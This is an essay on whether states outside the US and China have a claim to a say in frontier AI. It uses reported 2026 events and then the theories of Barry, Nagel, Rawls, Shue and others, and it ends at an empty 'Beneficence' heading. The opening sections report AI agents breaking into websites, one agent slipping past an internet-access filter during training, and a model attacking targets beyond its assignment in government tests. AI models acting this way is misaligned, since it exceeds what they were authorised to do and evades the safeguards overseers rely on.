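# Do states outside the AI frontier have a claim to a say in how frontier AI is developed?

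## Who decides about frontier AI, and what a say would mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, including those that their makers are still training or testing. As of late 2026, only companies in the United States (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others) and a group of developers in China build such systems. The United States and China are the leading states because their governments can regulate or stop these companies. Every other state is a non-leading state. Non-leading states with substantial wealth, industry or diplomatic influence, such as Canada, Japan and India, are middle powers.

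Frontier developers sell their products across much of the world, and their accidents also cross borders. In 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that some of its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks online on their own) had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Australia made none of the decisions that led to this. Whether a state in that position has a claim to a say in such decisions depends partly on what they are and who makes them now.

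### Four decisions, and who took them in 2026

A developer decides whether to train a system and at what scale. It then decides what to test for, who runs the tests, and what result would count as failing. Next it decides whether and how to release the system. This is rarely a simple yes or no, because a company can give a model to some customers and withhold it from others, or sell it with certain abilities blocked. The developer can also pause at any point, and somebody then has to decide when to start again.

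OpenAI paused training more than once in 2026. In July, a large group of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). A wider pause followed in September. Press Trust of India (September 2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, attributed it to an agent that got around a filter on its internet access during training and put questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press (September 2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, linked the same pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. The accounts differ on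 the cause, but in both OpenAI chose to stop, and it said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, which left the decision about when to restart to OpenAI as well.

The release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, went much the same way. On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for hacking ability, on a scale the company wrote itself. Astra was its first model to reach that level. Two days later OpenAI began supplying it to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow. Axios (September 2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, reported that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking capabilities.

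One non-leading state, the UK, did take part in the testing. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, examined a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's safety filters for hacking switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a simulated attack on targets outside its assignment, which nobody had asked for, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026). The institute reported this on 28 September, more than three weeks after the rollout had begun. It may well have told OpenAI earlier, but the decision to release was still OpenAI's.

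On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what its testers authorised (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The company itself ran the tests, interpreted the results and decided not to release the model.

The US government can overrule a company's decision to release a model. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) recounts that in June it revoked foreign access to two Anthropic models and barred OpenAI from publicly releasing GPT-5.6, then lifted both restrictions. But it has mostly chosen less forceful measures. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence",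 or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Under deadlines agreed later, each company is to set up an internal team and hire its own outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to convene an independent board committee by 31 January 2027 to review whether it is keeping to the accord, as Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* reports from a White House statement. The companies are also to adopt minimum standards for the internal controls that prevent models from entering computer systems without authorization. Foreign governments have no part in the arrangement.

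All of these cases are American, and nothing in them shows how Chinese developers and Chinese authorities divide the same decisions between them.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The two leading states, the US and China, held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 during their regular trade negotiations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington and announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel through which each government could alert the other to AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the White House's promise that the dialogue would meet by November. Much was left open, and an investor whom AFP asked for comment wondered whether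 the text defined an "incident" at all, for example as a stolen model or a market crash, and who would run the channel on each side.

Little came out of November that anyone can check. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Of the items on the agenda, this came closest to one of the four decisions, but exchanging methods would leave each side free to decide whether to test and what to release. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported in mid-November that the incident channel was not yet working and that senior officials were relying on direct contact with one another.

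Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told CNBC that both presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The agreement is known from his account. No written statement after the talks mentioned it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's foreign ministry said the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep the technology under human control, but mentioned no specific limits on military systems. It adds that Xi and President Biden had already agreed in 2024 to leave decisions on nuclear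 weapons to humans, so the new understanding, if it holds, extends the earlier one to major military operations. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or who would monitor it.

The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. If it took place, its results do not appear to be public.

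By late November, the dialogue had produced an incident channel that did not yet work, a plan to compare testing methods and an oral understanding about war. None of these governs whether a company trains or releases a model. The dialogue also includes only the United States and China. If the incident channel had been running when OpenAI's agents entered the Australian portal, it would have connected Washington with Beijing, and Australia would have had to learn of the incident another way.

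The United States does involve other states in securing AI supply chains. A few days before the Shenzhen meeting, it signed a declaration on the subject with nine partners (Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates). The signatories promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology and to protect the ports, power and networks the industry relies on. As VOA describes it, the declaration gives the nine partners duties in guarding the supply chain but no part in deciding what the American companies it supplies will train or release.

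### How concentrated development is

The United States and China host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, according to *Capability club*, an early 2026 article from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank. Together, the two countries released 73 of the world's 86 cutting-edge AI models in 2024, or about 85%.

The 13 models from elsewhere do not show that other countries had reached the frontier, because "cutting-edge" is a looser category than "frontier". The count is also two years old. The capacity figure measures where the machines are, not who controls them. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports, for example, that on 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its export rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. A country can therefore host the chips while the US government decides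 who may rent them. If anything, the 10% of capacity outside the two leading states overstates how much other governments control.

Cost helps explain why the pattern persists. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites a projection that training a single leading model will cost a billion dollars by 2027. ECFR judges that catching up with the United States or China is probably beyond the budget of any middle power acting alone, and proposes that middle powers pool their money.

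### Three kinds of outsider

Non-leading states are alike in that none of their companies builds frontier AI, but they differ widely in other ways.

The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits on advanced chips. The United States and China both want a say over where those machines go. UDN's *中荷外長會晤 雙方認可有必要開展人工智慧國際合作* reports that American restrictions prevent ASML from selling its newer machines to mainland China, which holds back Chinese chipmaking. In late November the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, went to Beijing, where he and his Chinese counterpart issued a joint statement that backed international rules for military AI and stressed the value of their talks on export controls. El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that Berendsen has insisted that export controls are his own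 country's decision and has urged that a US bill to tighten them not pass. His need to insist suggests that the decision is not entirely Dutch, though ASML still gives the Netherlands some bargaining power.

Australia is a rich American ally that signed the supply-chain declaration, but it has no frontier developer and no company comparable to ASML. It can buy the best models when American companies and the American government let it. It can also pay for its own experts and cyber defences. Its ministers can get a hearing in Washington, but that hearing depends on goodwill.

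Low-income countries face a more basic problem. Only 27% of their people use the internet, according to International Telecommunication Union figures cited by Okolo and Raji. In Africa the share is 37%, against 67% worldwide. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024, and by July 2025 about 13 African countries had national strategies or draft policies. But the continental strategy isn't binding, and Okolo and Raji observe that the better-known international frameworks, such as the AI principles of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), gained ground without most countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America. A low-income country has little to withhold from frontier developers and few customers whose loss they would notice.

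An argument that supports the claim of one of these countries may therefore not support another's. If supplying a vital part earns a state a say, the Dutch have a case that a low-income country lacks. An argument based on need favours the low-income country.

### Four degrees of a say

A claim to a say is a claim to take part in a decision, and a state can take part to a greater or lesser degree. For example, Australia might claim a say in the release of a model like Astra.

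The least Australia could ask is to be informed. OpenAI or the US government would tell it in advance what the model can do and when it will go on sale, or tell it quickly when something has gone wrong. A warning before release would let the government patch its networks, while a report afterwards would only help it assess the damage. If Australia were consulted, it could also state its objections before the decision, and the decision-maker would have to consider them. Serious consultation would also require the decision-maker to give a reason for rejecting the objections, though it could still reject them. With a vote, Australia's view would count towards the outcome under some agreed rule, and any voter, including OpenAI, Washington or Australia, could be outvoted. A veto would let Australia block the release alone.

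A state with a veto could keep a model off the market but could not make anyone train a safer one. If every non-leading state had a veto, any one of them could halt a release everywhere. A state can also have more say in some decisions than in others, such as a right to be consulted on testing but only to be informed about training runs. Britain's role in testing Astra was somewhere between being informed and being consulted, and it depended on access that OpenAI gave.

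A claim to a say is different from leverage. The Dutch government can slow chipmaking, and therefore the training of models, by refusing ASML a licence to export its chipmaking machines. That gives the Netherlands bargaining power, which may get it a say. But it doesn't establish a claim to one, which would remain even if a rival to ASML appeared and the Netherlands lost its leverage.

### A say and a share of the benefits

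States asking for inclusion also make a separate claim to benefit from AI, through such things as cheap access to models, medical advances, tax revenue and protection from hackers. *Voice and Access in AI* (Adan, Trager and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes having a say from sharing in the benefits, both in its title and in much of its advice. It recommends better internet connections and AI education to widen access, and stronger regional bodies to give the countries of Africa, Latin America and much of Asia more voice.

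A country can benefit from frontier AI without having a say in how it is developed, and vice versa. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic offered its Mythos model to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, which gave them a benefit but no vote. A country where few people are online could have a vote on the release of every frontier model and still gain almost nothing from them. A country that wanted no AI would have no use for a share of the benefits, but it might reasonably want a say about the risks.

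Official statements tend to blur the difference between sharing in AI's benefits and having a say in its development. When China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, responded to the supply-chain declaration, she said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings. The first point is compatible with two governments and a dozen companies deciding everything, provided that they share the proceeds. ECFR, writing for middle powers, likewise puts guaranteed access to frontier models first and notes that most middle powers currently take little interest in joint governance. A government may have good practical reasons to put access first, but whoever grants that access can also withdraw it, as Anthropic's foreign customers learned in June.

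### The question

Do non-leading states have a claim to a say in whether frontier AI systems are trained, how developers test them, who may use them and when work on them should stop? If so, what is the ground for that claim, which of the four degrees of say does it support, and does it hold for every non-leading state or only for some? A few companies and two governments now make these decisions, and others would like to be consulted. Neither fact settles the question, because many people rightly make decisions that affect others without asking them.

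Much depends on whether the claim is one of justice or a humanitarian one. A claim of justice is a claim to something that others owe the claimant as a right, and on a narrow view such claims arise only among those who share institutions or practices. A humanitarian claim is a claim to help that any person or people in serious need has on those able to give it, whatever their relationship. A people could have an overwhelming humanitarian claim to medicine or protection, and it would still be an open question whether anyone owed them a vote.

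## Claims of justice and humanitarian claims

The distinction between humanitarian claims and claims of justice comes from a debate about world poverty. In "Humanity and Justice in Global Perspective" (1982), the British political philosopher Brian Barry argued that rich countries had two reasons to transfer resources to poor ones. The humanitarian reason was that people were suffering and rich countries could help, and the reason of justice was that poor countries had a right to some of what rich countries held. Barry had made much of the same case in a lecture at Harvard, *Do Countries Have Moral Obligations?* (1980).

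### Barry on help and entitlement

Barry's argument from humanity comes from the philosopher Peter Singer, according to Pomona College course notes on Barry's essay. Singer imagined a passer-by who sees a child drowning and can easily pull it out. Nearly everyone agrees that the passer-by must do so. Singer concluded that people with money to spare must also pay to save starving children far away, because being able to help a child in danger is enough to create the duty, even if the helper doesn't know the child or live in the same country.

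Barry's argument from justice is longer because "justice" can mean several things, including keeping agreements, paying a fair price, and doing one's share in a common practice from which one benefits. Barry grouped these three as forms of reciprocity and thought that none of them would move much money from rich countries to poor ones. Rich countries had signed no treaty that promised large transfers. Some multinational companies did cheat poor countries by misstating the prices of their imports and exports to avoid tax, but correcting that would move only a limited amount of money. And a country can fail to do its share only in a practice that already exists, and there was no worldwide practice of relieving poverty.

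Reciprocity would also give most outsiders little claim to a say in frontier AI. If a treaty promised a state consultation before each release, that state could insist on being consulted without showing that it was poor or in danger. But neither the White House accord nor the supply-chain declaration contains such a promise.

Barry therefore relied on a fourth meaning, which he called justice as equal rights. Nobody made the oil or copper in the ground, so nobody has a special claim to it, and Barry concluded that everybody has an equal claim. He recognised that most differences in wealth have other causes, such as machinery, roads and schooling. But people in rich countries largely inherited these things, so he thought their own effort earned them only some of the credit for their prosperity. He proposed an international tax on extracting natural resources and another on the income of countries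 with more than about $4,000 a head. The proceeds would go to countries with few resources and to those with about $1,500 a head or less.

The humanitarian argument and the argument from justice both support moving money from rich to poor, but Barry argued that who controls the money depends on which argument justifies the transfer. A humanitarian transfer fails if it relieves nobody's suffering, so a donor has reason to send food instead of cash or to attach conditions. By contrast, money owed as a matter of justice belongs to the recipient country, which may use it well or badly. Barry compared this to wages. If a man spends his pay on drink while his children go hungry, other people may well step in, but his employer still has to pay him.

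Barry also held that justice concerns rights and powers as well as resources, and that countries as well as individuals can hold them. This leaves room for a claim of justice about who decides, although Barry asked only for transfers. A country that received money from the taxes he proposed could decide how to spend it, but would get no vote on how richer countries ran the industries that paid those taxes.

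The equal rights Barry described don't depend on shared institutions, either. He observed that exchanging apples now for oranges later requires a practice of promising, but two people with equal claims to one apple can divide it without any such practice. Governments would have to create institutions to collect the taxes he proposed, and he thought they should, as a way to satisfy a claim that already existed.

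### Nagel's argument, step by step

Thomas Nagel, an American philosopher, reverses that order in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), arguing that claims to equal treatment arise only once people live under a common state. His subject is socio-economic justice, which concerns how fairly a society's institutions treat its members. He sets aside war crimes and other violations of basic rights, which he thinks are wrong everywhere. The argument has five premises.

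1. Every person has basic rights against everyone else, and a claim to help in extreme need on anyone able to give it.
2. A state forces its members to obey its rules, and it acts in their name.
3. Whoever makes this double demand on people owes them a justification, which has to cover any arbitrary inequalities that the rules produce.
4. A state does not make this demand on outsiders, even when its rules affect them greatly.
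5. Nobody has a duty to enter into such a relationship with outsiders.

It follows that members of a state owe one another fair institutions but owe outsiders only respect for their basic rights and relief from extreme need.

The first premise is the least controversial. Nagel bases it on our ability to put ourselves in another person's place. The interests at stake are so basic, and the burdens usually so much lighter, that anyone can see why everyone should have this protection. He requires people to help only when they can do so without seriously sacrificing their own aims.

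The argument depends mainly on the second and third premises. Few people choose their country, and they cannot simply resign from it. The state expects them to uphold its laws, including those they disagree with, and holds them responsible for what it does on their behalf. In a sense, they are its authors as well as its subjects. If the laws give some people much worse prospects because of their race, sex or parents' wealth, those people can ask why they should keep supporting the state. Nagel thinks that without a good answer, the state would be ruling them by force alone.

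Under Nagel's theory, members can demand democratic government and equal citizenship, as well as equal opportunity and a fairer distribution of wealth. All of these claims depend on membership, so an outsider who has no claim to a fair share has no claim to a vote either.

Of the premises, the fourth most directly affects non-leading states. Nagel illustrates it with immigration law. A country enforces border rules that can ruin the plans of somebody who lives elsewhere, but it does not make those rules in that person's name or ask that person to support them. It therefore has to show only that the rules respect the person's basic rights, and it need not give foreigners' interests the same weight as citizens'. In Nagel's view, a large effect on someone's life is not enough to create a claim to equal treatment.

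The same reasoning would apply to the US government's decision in June 2026 to cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models. A Canadian company that lost access may have suffered badly. But the US government did not act in the name of Canadians or ask them to uphold its decision, so on Nagel's premises Canada could not demand a vote on it. Canada could still object if the decision violated basic rights or left people in extreme need.

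Nagel thinks states have a right to be left alone only so long as they do not harm others. This condition matters to Australia because OpenAI's agents entered an Australian government portal. Nagel also accepts that turning away people in extreme danger can violate their human rights.

Nagel's notion of acting in someone's name extends to people who have no vote. When the legal scholar Robert Post asked him about colonies and military occupations, Nagel replied that a government imposed by foreigners also owes its subjects justice, because it claims authority over them and expects them to support its laws. If a leading state came to rule foreigners in that way, Nagel's argument would give them a claim of justice against it.

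The fifth premise answers the objection that states should create common institutions if justice depends on having them. Nagel compares citizenship to family life. Parents have strong obligations to their children, but nobody is obliged to have children. By the same reasoning, a government may decline to join others under a common authority over AI without wronging anyone. Lowry (2008), in *Global Justice and Two Kinds of Liberalism*, argues against this premise, while Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel, in *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?*, dispute Nagel's thesis that there is no justice outside the state.

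Existing international bodies do not change Nagel's conclusion. He regards them as the product of bargaining between governments, each of which answers to its own people. They act for the states that set them up and do not ask individuals to accept their authority as citizens accept a state's. So even the World Trade Organization, whose rules affect workers across the world, does not make those workers members of one political society.

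Oddly, this means a government can reduce what it owes people by asking less of them, even if what it does to them is just as severe. Nagel would reply that the basic rights in his first premise protect outsiders from the worst treatment. He and cosmopolitans disagree largely over whether that protection is enough. Cosmopolitans think that everyone owes everyone fair terms in principle, and that separate states are at best a means of providing them. Nagel finds it difficult to choose between the two views and says only that his own is probably correct. He also concedes that his view is very convenient for people in rich countries, though that does not make it false.

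### What Rawls gives to peoples

John Rawls, another American philosopher, agreed with Nagel that the principles for a single society do not simply extend to the world, but gave outsiders more standing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* traces the modern debate about distribution between countries largely to his *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In that book, Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in it. He argued that they would permit inequalities of wealth only if these made the worst-off group as well off as possible, a rule known as the difference principle.

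In *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples*, the philosopher Thomas Pogge describes Rawls's method as holding a second session, on relations between societies, once the principles for a single society are in place. The parties to this session represent whole peoples. A people, for Rawls, is a group with a common culture, history or sentiment, and it usually has its own state.

Rawls set out eight principles in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Justice* (2015) summarises them. Under these principles, peoples are free, independent and equal. They must keep their treaties, stay out of one another's affairs, respect human rights and observe limits in war. They must also help any people whose circumstances prevent it from having a just or decent government.

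This duty of assistance ends once a people has institutions under which it can govern itself and its members can lead decent lives. Rawls saw nothing morally troubling in whatever inequality remained after that. In his view, if one people then becomes ten times as rich as another, the poorer people has no claim on the richer one for that reason.

Rawls took this position partly because he thought that a people's wealth depended mainly on its political culture, its institutions and the industriousness of its members, and that money from outside would do little to change these. Pogge disagrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he points out that other countries let whoever seizes power in a state borrow in its name and sell its resources, which rewards people for seizing power. Critics of Rawls add that rich countries can use their position to shape the rules of trade in their own favour.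 If they are right, a people can have decent institutions and still have good reason to mind how rich and powerful others become. Rawls's defenders reply that he was mainly arguing against the idea that natural resources make countries prosper, and that his position is subtler than his critics allow.

Rawls, unlike Nagel, gives peoples equal standing when they settle the terms on which they deal with one another. Kenya as a people could therefore object that the common rules did not treat it as an equal, even if every Kenyan had enough to live on. Nagel thinks that respect for other societies comes from the human rights of the individuals in them, and that peoples have no separate moral status. On his view, Kenya's claims on the United States are only those of individual Kenyans, and these are quite limited.

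It is less clear how much of a say this gives Kenya in practice. Rawls's second session is a thought experiment, and a philosopher could carefully consider Kenyan interests in it without consulting any Kenyan official. Rawls also favoured real international institutions for matters such as trade and borrowing, and equal peoples could presumably expect a hearing in those. But under his principles peoples must also stay out of one another's affairs, and an American government could cite this to justify refusing to discuss a training run in Texas. Kenya's say therefore depends largely on whether frontier AI is a domestic matter or one that needs common rules, and the eight principles do not settle that.

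Not every state outside the frontier would qualify, either. Rawls gives equal standing to liberal peoples and to those he calls "decent". A religious state without elections could count as decent if it followed due process and did not persecute its minorities. In his view, a government that violates its people's human rights loses its claim to equal respect.

### How the two kinds of claim differ

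Need is enough for a humanitarian claim, but a claim of justice requires a more particular ground, and the philosophers disagree about what it is. For Nagel it is membership of a state, for Barry it is an equal right to things that nobody earned, and for Rawls it is the equal status of peoples. A government that says justice entitles it to a say in frontier AI therefore has to explain what kind of justice it means. Nagel would dismiss an appeal to common ownership of the earth, and Barry would not require a common state.

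Humanitarian claims also have an upper limit. Lowry describes humanitarian duties as set by a threshold, above which it doesn't matter how much anyone has, while the duties of citizens to one another depend on how they compare. This describes Nagel's theory well, but it does not cover every claim of justice. A government that breaks a promise to consult its neighbour wrongs that neighbour, however rich or poor the two are. And Rawls's duty of assistance stops at a threshold like a humanitarian duty, although it holds between equals like a duty of justice.

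Whether humanitarian claims or claims of justice are more stringent depends on what "stringent" means. Humanitarian claims are more urgent. Nagel says that extreme poverty is a more pressing moral problem than the one he is writing about, and that the well-off clearly have to help whatever the right theory of justice is. But people can be excused from a humanitarian duty if helping would burden them too much, and they have a good deal of choice about how to help. A claim of justice is harder to set aside. An employer can't withhold wages on the grounds that the worker has savings or that a charity would make better use of the money.

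For non-leading states, the most important difference between humanitarian claims and claims of justice is whether the claimant is entitled to take part in deciding. A patient who needs medicine has a humanitarian claim to relief. She may know better than the donor what she needs, which is a good reason to ask her, but the medicine works just as well if she had no part in the decision to send it. On Nagel's account, by contrast, citizens can demand political equality itself, so a government that made them all comfortable but denied them the vote would still be treating them unjustly.

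Even citizens do not get a say in everything. Nagel does not expect people to treat everyone equally in their private dealings, but he thinks the state must justify the system of law that allows those dealings and enforces their results. American citizens cannot vote on whether OpenAI releases Astra, but they can vote for the Congress that could regulate such releases. If non-leading states had a claim of the same kind, it would most naturally be a claim to help make the rules on testing and release, because a vote on each model would give them more say than American citizens have.

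### An example with numbers

Suppose a leading state and an outsider have the same population, and a decent life requires 15 units of resources per person. The leading state has 100 units per person and the outsider has 20. Frontier AI then raises the leading state to 300 and the outsider to 25.

The outsider has no humanitarian claim before or after the change, because it starts 5 units above the minimum and ends 10 units above it. The leading state's gain of 200 makes no difference to this. If AI had instead destroyed some of the outsider's industries and pushed it down to 12, the outsider would have had a claim to the missing 3 units. That claim would have been the same size if the leading state had stayed at 100, although a country with 300 can meet it more easily.

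A country's average can hide humanitarian claims. As Barry pointed out, only individuals suffer, so humanitarian claims have to be assessed at the level of individuals. If a quarter of the outsider's people live on 10 units and the rest on 30, the average is still 25, which makes the country as a whole look as if it needs nothing. But that quarter is below the minimum and has a humanitarian claim.

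A comparative claim, by contrast, depends on how much the outsider has relative to the leading state. The gap between the two countries grows from 80 units to 275, and the leading state goes from having 5 times as much as the outsider to 12 times as much. If justice required equal shares, each country should have had 60 units before AI and 162.5 afterwards. The outsider's shortfall would have risen from 40 to 137.5, even though its people are better off than they were.

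Equal shares are the simplest comparative standard, but few philosophers would apply them so mechanically. Under the difference principle, the size of the gap would matter less than what other arrangements were possible. If different rules on taxes or licences could have produced 250 for the leading state and 40 for the outsider, the outsider could complain about the missing 15. If no arrangement could have given it more than 25, it would have no complaint, despite the gap of 275. But with so many more resources to distribute, it would be surprising if 25 were the most it could have had.

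All of this assumes that some comparative standard applies between the two countries. Nagel would say none does, since they share no state. Rawls would say the same once the outsider had decent institutions. Barry would favour some transfer, though not necessarily an equal split. All three could accept the example's figures and still disagree about what the leading state owes.

They would also need more than the figures to say who should decide about AI. Suppose the leading state hands over 137.5 units, so that each country has 162.5. That fully meets even the demand for equal shares, but the leading state can still decide by itself which systems its companies train and release. Or suppose the outsider gets a vote on the release of a new model and loses. The release goes ahead, and the countries end up with 300 and 25, as they would have without the vote.

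The outsider needs a further premise about who is entitled to take part before the figures can support a claim to a vote. Within a state, that entitlement comes from citizenship, largely regardless of income. A citizen with 300 units and one with 25 each have one vote, and both keep it however AI changes their incomes.

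## What humanitarian claims can secure

Even if nobody can supply that premise, and leading states owe outsiders only humanitarian help, that help could still be a great deal. Suppose a company in a leading state has a model that can guide a nurse through examining a feverish child and choosing which of the drugs on her shelf to use. The company could offer this service to rural clinics in Malawi, a low-income country, where the nurses often have no doctor to ask. Malawi may well have a claim to the service, but it is harder to see how that claim would give it a say in what the company builds.

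### The duty to rescue

The case resembles Singer's example of the drowning child. *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer 1972) gives two versions of the principle behind that example. The stronger version says people ought to prevent anything bad if they can do so without sacrificing something of comparable moral importance. The weaker version requires them to act only when the outcome would be very bad and they can prevent it without sacrificing anything morally significant. The weaker version is enough to require the company to help the clinics, provided that the model already exists and running it in Malawi costs the company little.

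Singer concluded that relief is a duty and that withholding it is wrong, so a humanitarian claim is more than an appeal to generosity. He was writing about nine million refugees from East Bengal. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, but the world had given only about £65 million. Britain had given £14.75 million, while its share of the cost of developing Concorde had passed £275 million.

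The company also can't excuse itself by pointing to others who could help. Singer considers a donor who thinks he owes only £5 because that would be enough if everyone in his position gave the same. He would be right if the others were giving, but they aren't. Likewise, the company can point to the World Bank or a rival developer only if one of them is going to help the clinics.

Singer accepts that his principle would no longer apply if there were nothing bad left that we could prevent without too great a sacrifice. The duty also covers only the rescue, so a drowning child has a claim to be pulled out of the water but not to a say in where the passer-by goes next.

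### Basic rights and participation

The American philosopher Henry Shue gives the person in need a stronger position in *Basic Rights* (1980). On his account, someone with a right to something can demand that others guarantee their actual enjoyment of it against the usual threats. Some rights, such as physical security, are basic because nobody can enjoy any other right without them. Someone the police may beat for attending a meeting doesn't enjoy freedom of assembly, even if it is in the constitution. Shue argues that subsistence is basic for the same reason, since hunger and disease can also stop people from exercising all their other rights.

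His list of what subsistence includes, quoted in Nickel's *Poverty and Rights*, covers clean air and water, adequate food, clothing and shelter, and minimal preventive health care. A service that helped small farmers grow enough maize would easily fit this list. The fever service fits less well because it treats children who are already ill, though a version that also told nurses which vaccinations a child had missed would count.

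Shue credits Mark Wicclair with the objection that people could surely enjoy a right not to be tortured in a country that guaranteed nobody any food. A possible reply is that a starving man may have to put up with almost any abuse from whoever offers him a meal, so his protection is weaker than it looks. That seems right about many abuses, but it is less convincing as proof that he enjoys no rights at all, which Shue's all-or-nothing claim requires.

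Shue also offers a way to get from a claim to aid to a claim to a say. In *Liberty*, a chapter of the same book, Shue (2020) argues against the idea that poor countries can feed their people only by curtailing their liberties. He argues that political participation is as basic as food, for essentially the same reason. Applied to food, this would mean that if the officials who run the supply answer to nobody, people eat only as long as those officials choose to feed them.

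Shue acknowledges that it is controversial whether rights bind only one's own society or people everywhere, and he takes the wider view. If he is right, and a company in California comes to control how Malawian clinics treat fever, then Malawians seem to need some influence over that company as well as over their own health ministry. But the argument extends only as far as the company's control over what they need to live. It would support a say in the terms of the fever service, with no obvious extension to a model that the company trains to write software.

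In *Shue on Basic Rights*, Woodward (2002) contends that Shue's argument implies a duty to set up a world government to provide such a guarantee, and that this government's coercive power would endanger other rights the argument supports. This would be a serious problem if the guarantee had to be perfect, but Shue asks only for protection against the usual threats. A treaty, an enforceable contract or a copy of the model on Malawian computers might provide much of that protection.

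### A claim to benefit from AI

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, defend a broader claim. Everyone in the world, they argue, has a claim to benefit materially from the invention and use of advanced technologies, by which they mean technologies that can transform many areas of life and do enormous good. They call this the Central Claim. (Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, so one of the two writes from inside a frontier developer.)

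People must actually benefit for a humanitarian claim to be satisfied; an opportunity to benefit is not enough. If the fever service were open to every clinic in the world but needed an internet connection that Malawian clinics lacked, patients at those clinics would have received nothing that counts toward the claim. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do not specify how the benefit should be delivered. A company might give a service away or sell it cheaply, or governments might redistribute some of the profits.

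In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births, and kept them secret for more than three generations. In 1959 a Volvo engineer, Nils Bohlin, invented the modern three-point seat belt, and Volvo let other manufacturers use the design without paying royalties. The contrast is a good argument for sharing inventions, but it doesn't show that outsiders should have a say in how they are developed. Drivers around the world benefited from the seat belt although Volvo had not asked them about the design or the patent, and the Chamberlens could have put things right just by publishing their design.

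Gabriel and Kasirzadeh distinguish the Central Claim from a right to a say in how a technology is governed, and from a demand for measures to control its risks. They think both probably hold for many advanced technologies, but they don't argue for either in the paper. A government that wants a say in how frontier AI is developed therefore can't secure one by citing the Central Claim.

Two of their five arguments are based on shared knowledge and global economic institutions. The other three, based on human rights, beneficence and the circumstances of people's birth, would apply even between countries that had never dealt with each other.

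#### Human rights

People have human rights to the food, health care, education and shelter that a minimally decent life requires. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that people have a claim to a technology when it is the only way, or the best feasible way, to meet such a right.

They admit that AI doesn't often meet this condition yet. If training more nurses would save as many children as the fever service, Malawi has a claim to help but no particular claim to the model. They answer that technology can get around obstacles that hold up other kinds of help. Foreign aid comes with conditions and institutional reform can take decades, but low-income countries made real gains in income, education and health from mobile phones without waiting for either. The point is reasonable for phones, but whether it carries over to AI depends on whether the clinics have electricity and a signal.

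A more serious limit is that the claim ends once people's needs are met. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept this but note that the limit can move, because what counts as a minimally decent life depends partly on the technology of the time. If AI made it easy to diagnose most childhood illnesses, Malawians might come to have a right to that standard of care. They would still have no claim to more than a decent minimum, even if care in Boston became much better.

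Human rights also raise the question of who has to act if Malawi's government can't. On what Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call the institutionalist view, a person's own state has the duty first. If it fails, the duty passes to others who can help, such as richer countries or whoever controls the relevant technology. On the interactionist view, everyone, including companies, has the duty from the start, but with some discretion over how to fulfil it. They should do their fair share, and sometimes more when others are doing too little.

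Either view could put the duty on the company that owns the model, but the company would still have discretion over how to meet it. A company that paid for mosquito nets in Malawi might say that it had done its share and keep the fever service for paying customers. Singer would tell it to do more if children were still dying and it could help at little cost, but he would not care whether the help came from a model or from nets.

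#### Beneficence

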